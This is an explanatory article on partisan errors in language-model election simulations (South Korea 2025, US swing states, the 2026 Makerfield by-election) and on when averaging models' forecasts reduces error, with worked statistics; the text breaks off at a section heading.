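# Opposite partisan errors in language models' election predictions, and whether averaging models reduces them

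## How prediction errors are signed, and when averaging shrinks them

Mostly for practical reasons, researchers have begun to predict elections with large language models (LLMs), the AI systems that generate responses in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) reports that response rates to telephone surveys fell from over 35 percent in the 1990s to 6 percent in 2018. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (Kang, 2026) puts the cost of simulating 5,000 South Korean voters at about 25 cents, compared with 50,000 dollars or more for one wave of professional polling. Kang points out that, unlike a poll, which records what voters say they intend to do, a simulation records what a model outputs when given descriptions of voters.

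Language models can err in opposite directions when predicting the same election. In Kang's simulation of South Korea's 2025 presidential election, one model overstated support for the progressive candidate and another overstated support for the conservative. The natural remedy is to combine several models' predictions into one, called an *ensemble*. The most basic ensemble is a *simple average*, which gives every model equal weight. Forecasters and statisticians showed long before language models existed that a simple average does at least as well as a model picked at random, but can easily do worse than the best model in the group.

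### Voter simulation and the direct question

In a *voter simulation*, the model chooses a candidate for each of many voter profiles, and the researcher adds up the votes. Kang's system, Dynamo-K, draws its 5,000 synthetic voters from a 2 percent sample of South Korea's 2020 census, keeping the real mix of age, sex, province, education and marital status. It then labels each voter progressive, moderate or conservative, using probabilities based on similar people's answers to a long-running social survey. That survey has no "don't know" option, and about a third of Koreans fall in each camp. Gallup Korea does allow "don't know", and when Kang counts those answers as moderate, the moderate share is 48 percent. Kang therefore reassigns some voters until the population matches Gallup's. The model then reads one profile at a time, with a description of the candidates and the campaign, and returns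 a short justification, a candidate's name and a confidence score. A candidate's predicted share is their fraction of all votes cast, excluding abstentions.

Each of those steps can introduce an error. An error in the census sample, the survey or the campaign description affects every model that uses the same materials.

A *direct question* asks the model for a vote share, an approval figure or a probability without simulating individual voters. Parikh and colleagues analyzed near-daily answers to such questions from the 2024 US presidential campaign. The prompt named an exit-poll question, such as whether the voter's opinion of Kamala Harris was favorable, and told the model to predict the result "by assigning percentages to each possible answer". On September 23, 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42 percent favorable, 51 unfavorable and 7 omitted. The researchers used a program to extract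 the percentages from the free-text answers, took the midpoint when a model gave a range, and rescaled figures that didn't sum to 100. Some models refused to give numbers and were left out of the comparison. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining models may therefore be unusually willing to commit to a figure.

The *partisan lean* of a prediction is the side it favors relative to the actual result. Neither method asks for the model's own political views. Other researchers study those, typically by giving a model statements from a political questionnaire and placing it on a left-right scale according to its answers. Kang separates such probing from simulated voting, and Parikh and colleagues likewise stress that they measure models' beliefs about the public, not their preferences. A model's political views and its prediction errors could well have a common cause, since a model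 that learned from text written mostly by one side might both agree with that side's statements and overestimate its support. But a model can also agree with one side and overestimate the other, just as a left-wing person can expect the right to win. Kang's main model, Qwen3, overstated support for the progressive candidate in the 2025 presidential election and for the conservative party in two parliamentary elections, and no fixed political opinion could produce that pattern by itself.

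### Signed errors in one race

In an invented race, Hill beat Reed by 52 percent to 48. Model A had predicted 58 percent for Hill, and Model B had predicted 44. The *signed error* is the predicted value minus the actual value, so Model A's error on Hill's share is +6 points and Model B's is −8.

The *mean absolute error* (MAE) is the average size of the errors over the candidates, ignoring sign. For $K$ candidates with predicted shares $\hat v_k$ and actual shares $v_k$,

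$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |\hat v_k - v_k|.$$

This is the usual headline figure, and Kang uses it too. Its weakness shows up if a Model C predicts 46 percent for Hill.

| Prediction | Hill's share | Signed error on Hill | Signed error on Reed | MAE | Margin error (Hill minus Reed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 58 | +6 | −6 | 6 | +12 |
| Model B | 44 | −8 | +8 | 8 | −16 |
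| Model C | 46 | −6 | +6 | 6 | −12 |
| Average of A and B | 51 | −1 | +1 | 1 | −2 |

Models A and C have the same MAE, but one predicts that Hill will win by 16 points and the other that Reed will win by 8. The MAEs alone don't show whether averaging the two models would cancel their errors or leave them unchanged.

The last column gives the *margin error*, the predicted lead of one candidate over the other minus the actual lead. Hill led by 4 points and Model A predicted a lead of 16, so its margin error is 12 points. In a two-candidate race, the margin error is always twice the share error, because each point a model wrongly gives to Hill it also takes from Reed. Model A's 12-point margin error and 6-point share error therefore describe the same error.

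Signed errors are harder to interpret when there is a third candidate. Suppose Hill took 46.8 percent of all votes, Reed 43.2 and a minor candidate 10. Hill's *two-party share*, her share of the votes cast for the two leading candidates, is still 52 percent. If a simulation leaves out the minor candidate and splits the vote 52 to 48, it overstates Hill by 5.2 points and Reed by 4.8 when measured against all votes, which looks like a poor prediction with no clear direction. Measured on the two-party share, its error is zero. A signed error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which candidate it refers to and which votes are in the denominator. Kang's often-repeated figures for the 2025 Korean race, +11.8 and 17.2 points, are one model's error on the progressive candidate and another model's error on the conservative, in a simulated race without the third candidate.

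The sign of an error also depends on which benchmark is treated as the truth. Parikh and colleagues compare the same model predictions of Donald Trump's favorability with five opinion polls, and the predictions fall below two of the polls and above the other three.

### The three-times rule

Call the smaller of two models' errors $a$ and the larger $b$, ignoring signs. If the errors point in opposite directions, they partly cancel, and the error of the average has size

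$$\frac{b-a}{2}.$$

The average's error is smaller than the better model's error, $a$, exactly when $b < 3a$, meaning the worse model's error is less than three times as large. In the invented race the errors are 6 and 8, so the condition holds, and the average misses by 1 point. If Model B had predicted 34, an error of −18, the average would be 46 and would miss by 6 points, the same as Model A. If Model B had predicted less than 34, the average would be less accurate than Model A alone.

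If both errors have the same sign, the average is off by $(a+b)/2$, which is never less than the smaller error, $a$. For example, predictions of 58 and 60 average to 59, which is off by 7, while the better model was off by 6.

In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) give a version of this rule for a person who averages a first guess with a second. They define a "gain range" in which the second guess makes the average more accurate than the first guess. If the second guess is on the opposite side of the truth from the first, its error can be up to three times as large. If it is on the same side, it must be more accurate than the first. The whole range is four times as wide as the first guess's error, so it narrows as the first guess improves. If Model A misses an election result by 6 points, Model B's prediction can fall anywhere in a 24-point band and the average will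 still improve on Model A, but if Model A misses by half a point, the band is only 2 points wide. Averaging can therefore easily make a nearly perfect prediction worse, and nobody knows which predictions are nearly perfect until the votes are counted.

An average with a smaller error can still predict the wrong winner. If Hill's true share is 50.5% and the models predict 53% and 46%, their average of 49.5% is closer to the truth than either prediction, but it predicts that Hill loses.

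### Bracketing

In *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (2006), Larrick and Soll coined the term *bracketing* for the favorable case, in which two predictions fall on opposite sides of the true value. They compared averaging with the typical judge, a much easier standard than the better judge. Someone who picks one of two models by a coin toss can expect an absolute error of $(a+b)/2$. The average has the same error without bracketing, but with bracketing its error falls to $(b-a)/2$, an improvement of $a$, the smaller of the two models' errors. In the invented race, the coin toss has an expected error of 7 points and the average an error of 1. Larrick and Soll found in a series of experiments that many people wrongly conclude that the average of two judges is no more accurate than the average judge.

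Herzog and Hertwig measured how often people's guesses bracket the truth by having 101 students estimate the dates of 40 historical events. The first guesses of two different students bracketed the true date 17.6 percent of the time, while two guesses from the same student did so only 7.9 percent of the time. Averaging a student's first guess with another student's improved accuracy by 7.1 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points for averaging it with the student's own second guess. Running a single language model several times is more like asking the same student again than asking a different one.

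Research on forecasting in general also gives reason to expect little bracketing. In *Forecast combinations*, a review of more than fifty years of research, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) write that forecasters would like their component forecasts to fall on opposite sides of the truth, but that this "rarely occurs in practice" because the forecasts usually rest on overlapping information and similar methods. Language models seem especially likely to err on the same side, because the major ones all learn from large portions of the public internet. On this view, two models missing an election in opposite directions would be surprising and need explaining, and forecasters could not count on finding such a pair in the next race.

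Forecasts for a yes-or-no question cannot bracket the outcome, because the outcome is always 0 or 1. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) defines the signed error of a probability forecast as $p - o$, where $p$ is the predicted probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If Hill wins, every forecast of Hill's chances below 1 is too low, and if Hill loses, every forecast above 0 is too high. All the models therefore err on the same side of any single question, and their average cannot beat the best of them. Over many questions, the average can still beat every individual model if different models are best on different questions.

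### Why disagreement helps

For more than two models there is a neat general result. Let $t$ be the true value, $p_1,\dots,p_n$ the predictions and $\bar p$ their simple average. Then

$$(\bar p - t)^2 \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(p_i - t)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(p_i - \bar p)^2.$$

The squared error of the average prediction equals the models' average squared error minus the variance of their predictions. This follows from writing each model's error as the error of the average prediction plus the difference between that model's prediction and the average. When we square this sum and take the mean over the models, the cross term vanishes because the differences sum to zero.

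In *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) derived the identity for groups of neural networks, including groups whose members are weighted unequally, and called the spread term the "ambiguity". They noted that the theory also holds for any other kind of predictor.

Models A and B have squared errors of 36 and 64, which average to 50. Their predictions each lie 7 points from their mean of 51, so the spread is 49 and the mean prediction has a squared error of 50 − 49 = 1. The pair that predicted 58 and 60 also has squared errors of 36 and 64, but its spread is only 1, so its mean prediction has a squared error of 50 − 1 = 49. The individual errors are the same size in both pairs, so the difference in the result comes from how far apart the predictions lie.

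The spread is never negative, so the average's squared error can never exceed the mean squared error of its members. This is the guarantee against a model picked at random. It does not extend to the best model, because the best model already beats the mean: 36 against 50 in both pairs. To win, the average needs a spread larger than that gap of 14. A spread of 49 clears it and a spread of 1 does not. (For two models with opposite errors, this condition reduces to the three-times rule.)

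One can calculate the spread before the election because it does not depend on the result. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that it sets a lower bound on the average squared error. If one model has Hill at 58 and another at 44, at least one of them must be wrong by 7 points or more. Agreement between models, however, does not show how large their errors are. Two models that both predict 58 have a spread of zero whether they are both right or both off by 20 points. Krogh and Vedelsby likewise note that the members of a strongly biased ensemble resemble one another, so the ensemble's error is about the same as a typical member's.

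### What more models can and cannot remove

Herzog and Hertwig write an estimate as the truth plus a systematic error plus a random error. For a group of models it helps to cut the systematic part in two:

$$e_i = s + l_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $e_i$ is model $i$'s signed error in a race, $s$ is the *shared error* that all the models make in the same direction, $l_i$ is the model's own lean, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise that changes from run to run.

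Noise shrinks with more runs or more simulated voters, even with a single model. With 5,000 simulated voters, Kang's 95 percent intervals for the leading candidates extend no more than about 1.4 points either way, and they account only for chance in which voters the simulation drew. Rerunning a model doesn't remove its own lean, but averaging it with models that lean differently can offset it. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the models share, such as those caused by reading the same flawed campaign description.

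In a single race nobody can separate these parts. The average of Models A and B misses by −1, and this may be a small shared error or just two leans that did not quite cancel. With results from many races one can measure the *error correlation*, that is, how strongly two models' signed errors rise and fall together. Suppose each of $n$ models has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of models has the same correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average's error is the sum of $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, divided by $n^2$, which simplifies to

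$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

As $n$ grows the second term goes to zero and the first stays put. Here are the typical errors (standard deviations) that follow if each model alone has a typical error of 6 points:

| Error correlation | 2 models | 4 models | 10 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

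At a correlation of 0.8, averaging an infinite number of models removes about a tenth of the typical error, and half of that gain comes from the second model. The returns diminish quickly even when the correlation is low. In Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, Soll says that going from one person to two helps as much as going from 10 to 50. By the formula, the difference is larger, because adding the second member reduces variance about six times as much as adding the forty that take a group from 10 to 50.

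Negative correlations would reduce the average's error even further, but only two models can have perfectly opposed errors. If one model's estimate is too high and another's is too low, a third model that misses must err in the same direction as one of them. When the errors of $n$ models have the same correlation between every pair, that correlation cannot fall below $-1/(n-1)$, or −1/3 for four models, because a variance cannot be negative.

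The formula assumes equally good models. *The Combination of Forecasts* (Bates and Granger, 1969; reprinted in a 2010 collection) combined two unequal sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and showed that the composite can have a lower mean squared error than either original. This result is stronger than the guarantee against a random pick, but it relies on setting the weights from past errors. Wang and colleagues explain that, in theory, the best possible weights never do worse than the best single forecast if the forecasts are unbiased and we know how their errors vary together. In practice, we have to estimate how the errors vary together, and equal weights aren't guaranteed to do as well as the best single forecast.

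For equal weights, the two-forecast case gives the three-times rule a more general form. Say the better model's errors have standard deviation $\sigma_1$, the worse model's have $\sigma_2$, and both average out to zero over many races. The simple average then beats the better model if

$$\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1} < \sqrt{\rho^2+3}-\rho.$$

With perfectly opposed errors ($\rho=-1$), the worse model's typical error can be up to 3 times the better model's before averaging stops helping. This is the same limit as before, and the highest at any correlation. The limit drops to 1.73 times with uncorrelated errors, 1.30 at a correlation of 0.5, and 1.11 at 0.8. For models that tend to err in the same direction, averaging helps only if they are almost equally accurate.

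The reasoning so far assumes that errors center on zero, which is risky for partisan errors. The usual correlation coefficient subtracts each model's mean error before comparing them, so a constant lean does not affect it. Herzog and Hertwig write that a low correlation among judges' errors "virtually guarantees bracketing", which holds for judges with no common bias. But if two models both overstate Hill's party by about 5 points in every race, with small independent variations, their errors are uncorrelated and they practically never bracket the result. Highly correlated models can also bracket the result. If one model's errors on Hill's party in three races are +9, +6 and +3, and another's are −3, −6 and −9, their correlation is +1, yet they bracket the result every time and their average misses by only +3, 0 and −3. Spiro reports the mean signed error, called "directional bias", alongside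 the correlation. Elections require both measures because the expected squared error of an average is its variance plus the square of its mean signed error, and only the variance shrinks automatically as models are added.

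## South Korea's 2025 presidential election: two models that missed in opposite directions

South Korea held a snap presidential election on June 3, 2025, after the Constitutional Court removed the conservative president, Yoon Suk Yeol, in April for declaring martial law the previous December. According to the certified count in *Election for South Korean Presidency* (2025), published by the elections nonprofit IFES, the progressive Lee Jae-myung won 17,287,513 votes (49.4 percent), the conservative Kim Moon-soo 14,395,639 (41.2 percent), and Lee Jun-seok of the small Reform Party 2,917,523 (8.3 percent). Below, "Lee" alone means Lee Jae-myung.

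Kang simulated the race as a contest between Lee and Kim only. Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, predicted a landslide for Lee, 61.3 percent to 38.7. EXAONE, from the Korean company LG, predicted a landslide for Kim, 58.4 to 41.6.

### From census record to simulated vote

Dynamo-K, the simulation system outlined earlier, divides its 5,000 census-based voters among South Korea's 17 provinces and large cities by population. It then uses simple rules to assign each voter an occupation, income level, housing type, religion and main news source.

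Each voter's political orientation is based on the Korean General Social Survey, which collected 21,055 responses between 2003 and 2023. The program matches voters to respondents by age group, sex, region and education, or by region alone if fewer than five respondents match. It also gives each voter five scores between 0 and 1 for their views on the role of government, the economy, social issues, national pride and reunification with the North. The scores are drawn at random around a different average for each camp. On social issues, for example, the average is 0.78 for progressives and 0.25 for conservatives.

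Kang adjusts the simulated electorate to match Gallup Korea's long-run figures, which makes it 26 percent conservative, 48 percent moderate and 26 percent progressive. The adjustment moves voters with mild views to a new camp first, and shifts their five scores 30 percent of the way toward that camp's average. The simulation therefore has as many conservatives as progressives, even though the country had just removed a conservative president through impeachment. With the two camps equal, a Lee win in the simulation would have to come from how the model has these people vote.

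The profile of a moderate describes someone who supports no party, has voted for both camps, and judges candidates on their personal qualities, economic record and freedom from scandal. The model is instructed to compare the two sides evenly and to answer as a real Korean voter would, "not from the AI's perspective". Kang wrote these instructions because 97 percent of simulated moderates had voted progressive in the first trials. The profiles of progressives and conservatives include a sentence about the party they tend to like. If the model's reply names nobody on the ballot, the program looks for the closest match and records an abstention if it finds none. About 1 percent of Qwen3's simulated voters abstained in 2025.

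Kang ran Qwen3, which has 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and EXAONE, which has 32 billion. Kang also ran two models with 8 billion parameters each: Meta's Llama 3.1 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### The errors on four measures

This table compares the two-candidate predictions with the official shares of 49.4 and 41.2 percent. Lee's actual two-party share was 54.5 percent and his actual lead 8.2 points. (Exact vote counts would change the errors by no more than 0.1 point.)

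| Prediction | Lee | Kim | Error on Lee | Error on Kim | Error on Lee's two-party share | Margin error (Lee minus Kim) | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 61.3 | 38.7 | +11.9 | −2.5 | +6.8 | +14.4 | 7.2 |
| EXAONE | 41.6 | 58.4 | −7.8 | +17.2 | −12.9 | −25.0 | 12.5 |
| Llama | 72.9 | 27.1 | +23.5 | −14.1 | +18.4 | +37.6 | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek | 63.7 | 36.3 | +14.3 | −4.9 | +9.2 | +19.2 | 9.6 |
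| Average of Qwen3 and EXAONE | 51.5 | 48.6 | +2.1 | +7.4 | −3.1 | −5.3 | 4.7 |
| Average of all four | 59.9 | 40.1 | +10.5 | −1.1 | +5.3 | +11.6 | 5.8 |

Kang's two headline figures are errors on different candidates. The first, +11.8, is Qwen3's error on Lee, calculated before rounding. The second, −17.2, is EXAONE's error on Kim, which was actually +17.2; Kang uses the minus sign to mark it as conservative. In a passage on the study's limitations, Kang mistakenly describes both as errors "on the same candidate". EXAONE's error on Lee was −7.8.

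Both headline errors are also inflated, because 9.4 percent of real voters chose someone who was not on the simulated ballot. A simulation that divided the two-candidate vote perfectly would give Lee 54.5 percent and Kim 45.5 percent, overstating Lee by 5.1 points and Kim by 4.3. Subtracting those amounts leaves Qwen3 overstating Lee by 6.8 points and EXAONE overstating Kim by 12.9.

The models err in opposite directions on every measure, but which model has the larger error depends on the measure. Qwen3 looks worse on Lee's raw share, but EXAONE's error is 1.7 to 1.9 times as large as Qwen3's on the two-party share and the margin.

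The two-party share is also imperfect because it drops Lee Jun-seok's supporters, who might not have split between the two main candidates as other voters did. Pietrewicz (2025), in *South Koreans Elect Lee Jae-myung as President*, describes his party as conservative. *균열의 재구성* ("Reconstructing the Cleavage"), a Korean study of how ideology shaped the 2025 vote, finds that his voters clustered in the center on economic and security questions but were clearly conservative on social ones. If all of them had voted for Kim instead, Lee Jae-myung would have had 49.9 percent of the two-candidate vote, and the errors would be +11.4 points for Qwen3 and −8.3 for EXAONE. If they had all voted for Lee Jae-myung, he would have had 58.3 percent, and the errors would be +3.0 and −16.7. The two models miss in opposite directions in both cases.

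Head-to-head polls suggest that the truth lay well between those extremes. fnnews' *Lee Jae-myung surpasses 50% in bilateral match* (2025) reported a poll, a week before the election, in which Lee beat Kim by 52 percent to 42, or 55.3 percent to 44.7 without the undecided. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DP's Lee still enjoys leads in hypothetical head-to-head races, but gap narrows* (2025) also reported Lee above 50 percent against a single conservative in a Gallup Korea survey, though both articles may be about the same survey. Compared with Lee's 55.3 percent, Qwen3's error is +6.0 points and EXAONE's is −13.7, close to the two-party errors in the table.

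Kang suggests that Qwen3 overestimated Lee's support partly because the missing candidate's voters probably came mostly from moderates and conservatives. Omitting that candidate does inflate Lee's raw share. But if those voters leaned conservative, the omission should have helped Kim more than Lee, so it cannot explain why Qwen3 predicted that Lee would win by 22.6 points.

### How good is the average?

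Kang treats the opposite errors as a strong argument for combining models, and points out that the average of Qwen3 and EXAONE is within 2.1 points of the actual result. That is true for Lee, but for Kim the average is 7.4 points too high, almost three times Qwen3's own error. Averaging two opposite errors beats the better model only if the larger error is less than three times the smaller. The larger error is about 1.5 times the smaller for Lee (+11.9 and −7.8) and about seven times for Kim (−2.5 and +17.2). On the two-party share, the average beats both models, with an error of −3.1 points, and gets the winner right.

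The average's MAE of 4.7 looks good next to 7.2 for Qwen3 and 12.5 for EXAONE. It is in fact the best score that any two-candidate prediction could get. The predicted shares add up to 100 and the two actual shares to 90.6, so the two signed errors must add up to +9.4, and their average size cannot be less than half of that. If $x$ is the predicted percentage for Lee, the rule is

$$\text{MAE} = \max\left(4.7,\; |x - 54.1|\right).$$

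Every prediction from 49.4 to 58.8 percent for Lee gets the same score of 4.7, whether it has Kim winning narrowly or Lee winning by 17.6 points. An uninformed 50–50 guess would also have scored 4.7, and would have been closer to Lee's raw share than the average was. On the two-party share, which does distinguish these predictions, the 50–50 guess misses by 4.5 points and the average by 3.1. Averaging helped, but its error was only about a point and a half smaller than that of the uninformed guess.

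The choice of models also matters. Three of the four models overstated Lee's share and EXAONE understated it, so only pairs that include EXAONE combine errors in opposite directions. Lee won 54.5 percent of the two-party vote, and the pair Kang chose misses that by 3.1 points. EXAONE and DeepSeek average 52.7 percent, about 1.9 points too low, while EXAONE and Llama average 57.3 percent, about 2.7 points too high. The average of all four models overstates Lee's share by 5.3 points, a smaller error than that of Qwen3, the best single model, but a larger one than that of any pair with EXAONE. Nobody could have known before the election that EXAONE was the model to include.

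Polls predicted Lee's lead much better than the models did. The final averages from four Korean poll aggregators put him ahead by 8.4 to 9.2 points, within a point of his real lead, while the average of Qwen3 and EXAONE put him ahead by 2.9. Kang reports an MAE of 7.3 points for the final polls, about the same as Qwen3's, but the MAE calculated from the aggregators' figures is between 2.1 and 3.6 points, even with undecided voters left in.

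### Moderates account for the whole gap

Kang reports that 74 percent of moderates voted for Lee when Qwen3 ran the simulation, and 32 percent when EXAONE did. These two numbers are enough to reproduce the national results. If every progressive votes for Lee and every conservative for Kim, and $m$ percent of moderates vote for Lee, then

$$\text{Lee's share} = 26 + 0.48\,m.$$

This gives 61.5 percent for Qwen3, compared with 61.3 in the simulation, and 41.4 percent for EXAONE, compared with 41.6. Either nearly all the progressives and conservatives voted for their own side in both models, or the defections canceled out. The difference between the models came from the moderates.

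Real moderates fell between the two, with about 60 percent backing Lee in the poll that fnnews reported. The formula gives Lee's actual two-party share when 59 percent of moderates back him, so the population that Kang built could have produced almost exactly the right answer if its moderates had voted like real ones.

The profile in the prompt describes moderates as about equally likely to vote for either side. Under the formula, a model that followed this description exactly would split moderates evenly and predict a 50–50 tie in any two-candidate race with this electorate. To get an election right, a model has to depart from the description in the right direction and by the right amount, based on the campaign summary and its own training. Qwen3 departed too far toward Lee, and EXAONE departed in the wrong direction. The average of the two has 53 percent of moderates voting for Lee, close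 to the even split in the prompt. This average came near the result partly because the result was itself not far from even.

### A plainer prompt gives both models the same lean

Kang's comparison of prompts is evidence against the view that Qwen3 is a progressive model and EXAONE a conservative one. In a second set of runs, Kang removed the descriptions of political orientation and the warnings against bias, leaving only a short instruction to pretend to be a Korean voter with certain demographics and choose a candidate.

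| | Moderates voting for Lee, full prompt | Moderates voting for Lee, plain prompt | MAE, full prompt | MAE, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 74% | 70% | 7.1 | 15.5 |
| EXAONE | 32% | 96% | 12.5 | 41.3 |

Kang does not list the vote shares from the plain prompt, but the MAE formula gives them. Since both models predicted the right winner, Qwen3 must have given Lee about 69.6 percent and EXAONE about 95.4 percent. These shares are almost the same as those for moderates alone, as one would expect if the model no longer has information about who is a moderate.

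With the plain prompt, both models overstated Lee's share, EXAONE by far more than Qwen3. Their average would give him 82.5 percent, a much larger error than Qwen3's alone. The opposite errors that make averaging attractive appeared only after Kang added instructions meant to remove a progressive bias. Those instructions cut Lee's share by about 8 points in Qwen3 and about 54 in EXAONE, which went from greatly overstating his share to understating it. We don't know why EXAONE reacted so strongly, because the full prompt changes many things at once and Kang did not add them one at a time.

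*FlockVote* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) reports similar reversals in simulations of American swing states in the 2024 presidential election. In Georgia, with no information about the candidates' policies, an April 2024 version of Alibaba's Qwen-Max had Kamala Harris ahead by 2.7 points, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had Donald Trump ahead by 3.8. When the researchers gave both models the same neutral summary of the candidates' positions, the models swapped sides, with Qwen-Max putting Trump ahead by 10.0 points and GPT-4o putting Harris ahead by 7.8.

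Smaller changes to the prompt can also shift a model's predictions. Zhou and colleagues tried eight neutral versions of the background text on Qwen-Max in Pennsylvania, and Democratic support ranged from 36.2 to 58.6 percent. That 22-point range is wider than the 19.7-point gap between Qwen3 and EXAONE in Korea. Some versions contained more detail than others, so wording alone may not explain the whole range. In another test, they reversed only the order of the candidates' names in the reply format. One simulated voter, a woman over 75, went from a 50 percent chance of voting for Harris and 30 percent for Trump to the reverse.

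Kang's confidence interval for Lee's predicted share in Qwen3, 59.9 to 62.7 percent, reflects only the random draw of synthetic voters, so it accounts for none of this. Kang gave each model only one version of the full prompt for the two-candidate race.

Some leans are harder to change. A September 2024 version of Qwen-Max had Harris ahead in Georgia by 8 to 16 points in all four contexts that Zhou and colleagues tried, including one they wrote to favor Trump. It takes several prompts to tell whether a model's lean is stable.

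### Adding the third candidate

Kang also tested the models on the 2025 race with Lee Jun-seok on the ballot. Kang reports three-candidate vote shares for Llama, DeepSeek and EXAONE but not for Qwen3, though Kang writes that Qwen3 too gave Lee Jun-seok far too many votes.

| | Lee | Kim | Lee Jun-seok | Error on Lee, two candidates | Error on Lee, three candidates | Two-party error, two candidates | Two-party error, three candidates |
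|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 58.6 | 27.6 | 13.8 | +23.5 | +9.2 | +18.4 | +13.5 |
| DeepSeek | 33.2 | 35.0 | 31.8 | +14.3 | −16.2 | +9.2 | −5.8 |
| EXAONE | 31.1 | 43.9 | 25.0 | −7.8 | −18.3 | −12.9 | −13.1 |
| Actual result | 49.4 | 41.2 | 8.3 | | | | |

Adding Lee Jun-seok as a third candidate changed DeepSeek's error on Lee Jae-myung from +14.3 to −16.2 points. Some of that swing arose because DeepSeek gave Lee Jun-seok almost four times his real share, which left less for the other two candidates. But the error in the two-party share, which excludes his votes, also changed sign. DeepSeek predicted that Lee Jae-myung would beat Kim by 27 points in the two-candidate race but finish narrowly behind him in the three-candidate race.

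DeepSeek and Llama drew essentially all of Lee Jun-seok's support from the progressive candidate, Lee Jae-myung. This is odd because Lee Jun-seok led a conservative party and his real voters were conservative on social issues. In DeepSeek, adding Lee Jun-seok to the race lowered Lee Jae-myung's share by 30.5 points and Kim's by only 1.3. In Llama, Lee Jae-myung lost 14.3 points and Kim gained half a point. EXAONE's result was more plausible, with about 58 percent of Lee Jun-seok's votes coming from Kim and 42 percent from Lee Jae-myung.

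EXAONE was also the steadiest on the two-party share, where its error barely changed because it still divided the votes between the two leading candidates in almost exactly the same way. Its error on Kim's raw share, the source of the −17.2 headline figure, shrank to +2.7. Looking only at that share would make the conservative lean seem to have nearly disappeared.

With three candidates, Llama and EXAONE make a better example of opposite errors than the pair in the headline. Their errors on Lee Jae-myung's two-party share are +13.5 and −13.1 points. Averaging their predictions nearly cancels these errors, giving him a 9.1-point lead over Kim, against a real lead of 8.2. But both models overstated Lee Jun-seok's share, so the average still gives him 19.4 percent, more than twice what he actually received.

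### Is the training data responsible?

Kang writes that the opposite leans are consistent with earlier findings that language models pick up political bias from their training text. EXAONE was trained on a lot of Korean text, while Kang describes Qwen3 as multilingual with an emphasis on Chinese. Korean text could well contain more conservative views of Lee than Chinese or English text does. But Kang did not test this explanation, and the four models differ in too many other ways for the results to show whether it is right.

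*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) gives some idea of how the models' language coverage differs. EXAONE 3.5, the predecessor of the version Kang used, was trained on an even mix of Korean and English. Qwen2.5, the predecessor of Qwen3, was trained on about twice as much text, in many languages including Korean. Meta's Llama 3 models do not officially support Korean. Llama's large error may therefore have as much to do with poor Korean as with politics.

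The models are also less independent than Kang's phrase "independently trained" suggests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that DeepSeek made this small model by training Llama 3.1 8B further on 800,000 examples. The two models in the Korean simulation therefore share Llama's initial training on text. In the two-candidate race they lean the same way, as one might expect. With three candidates they miss in opposite directions, by +13.5 and −5.8 on the two-party share. That difference must come from later training or from how each model responds to the prompt.

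EXAONE's reversal is equally hard to explain by saying that a model trained on Korean text leans conservative, because its training was the same when it gave Lee 95 percent as when it gave him 42. Training data could still matter in a more complicated way, for instance by shaping how EXAONE responds when told that a voter is a moderate who cares about scandals. Kang proposes a useful first test, comparing prompts in different languages. If EXAONE favored Kim when the same profiles and campaign summary were in Korean but not when they were in English, the language of the training text would be a much more likely explanation.

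## The 2026 Makerfield by-election: six models given the same voters

Kang simulated South Korea's election after it had happened. James Ransom of University College London and Richard Whittle of the University of Salford tried something similar on polling day, June 18, 2026, with six models and a single seat in the British Parliament, Makerfield in Greater Manchester. Its Labour MP had resigned so that Andy Burnham, Greater Manchester's popular mayor, could return to Parliament and challenge Keir Starmer for the Labour leadership and the post of prime minister. Burnham's main opponent in the by-election was Robert Kenyon of Reform UK, the right-wing party led by Nigel Farage.

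Burnham won easily, though four of the six models had predicted a win for Kenyon. The official count in UK Parliament's *By-election for the constituency of Makerfield on 18 June 2026* (2026) gives Burnham 24,927 votes (54.8 percent), Kenyon 15,696 (34.5 percent) and Rebecca Shepherd of Restore Britain, a new party to the right of Reform, 3,111 (6.8 percent). The other eleven candidates together received less than 4 percent.

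### One line per voter

According to University of Salford's *Most AI models predicted a Reform win in Makerfield* (2026), the researchers built an electorate of 42,265 synthetic voters from official figures on sex, age, ethnicity and household deprivation, assuming a turnout of 55 percent. Each model received a one-line description of one voter at a time, along with a briefing and the names of all fourteen candidates, and picked a candidate. The researchers shuffled the names each time so no candidate could benefit from a fixed position. Unlike the profiles in Kang's system, the descriptions included nothing about the voter's politics.

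*Simulating the Makerfield by-election with LLMs* (2026), which the researchers published after the polls closed but before the result, describes the one-page briefing. The briefing explained what the election was for and why it was attracting so much interest, and summarized national polls and recent local election results. Because the simulation came before the count, no model could have learned the result in training.

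OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, xAI's Grok-4.3, Google's Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and DeepSeek-v4-flash each simulated the votes of the full electorate. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 cost too much for that, so each simulated only 1 percent of it, or about 420 people. Random variation in a model's votes adds an error of about half a point either way to a full run, but nearly 5 points to a 1 percent pilot. Most of the six were among their makers' cheaper models, and all ran with minimal reasoning, so more capable models might do better.

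### All six overstated Reform

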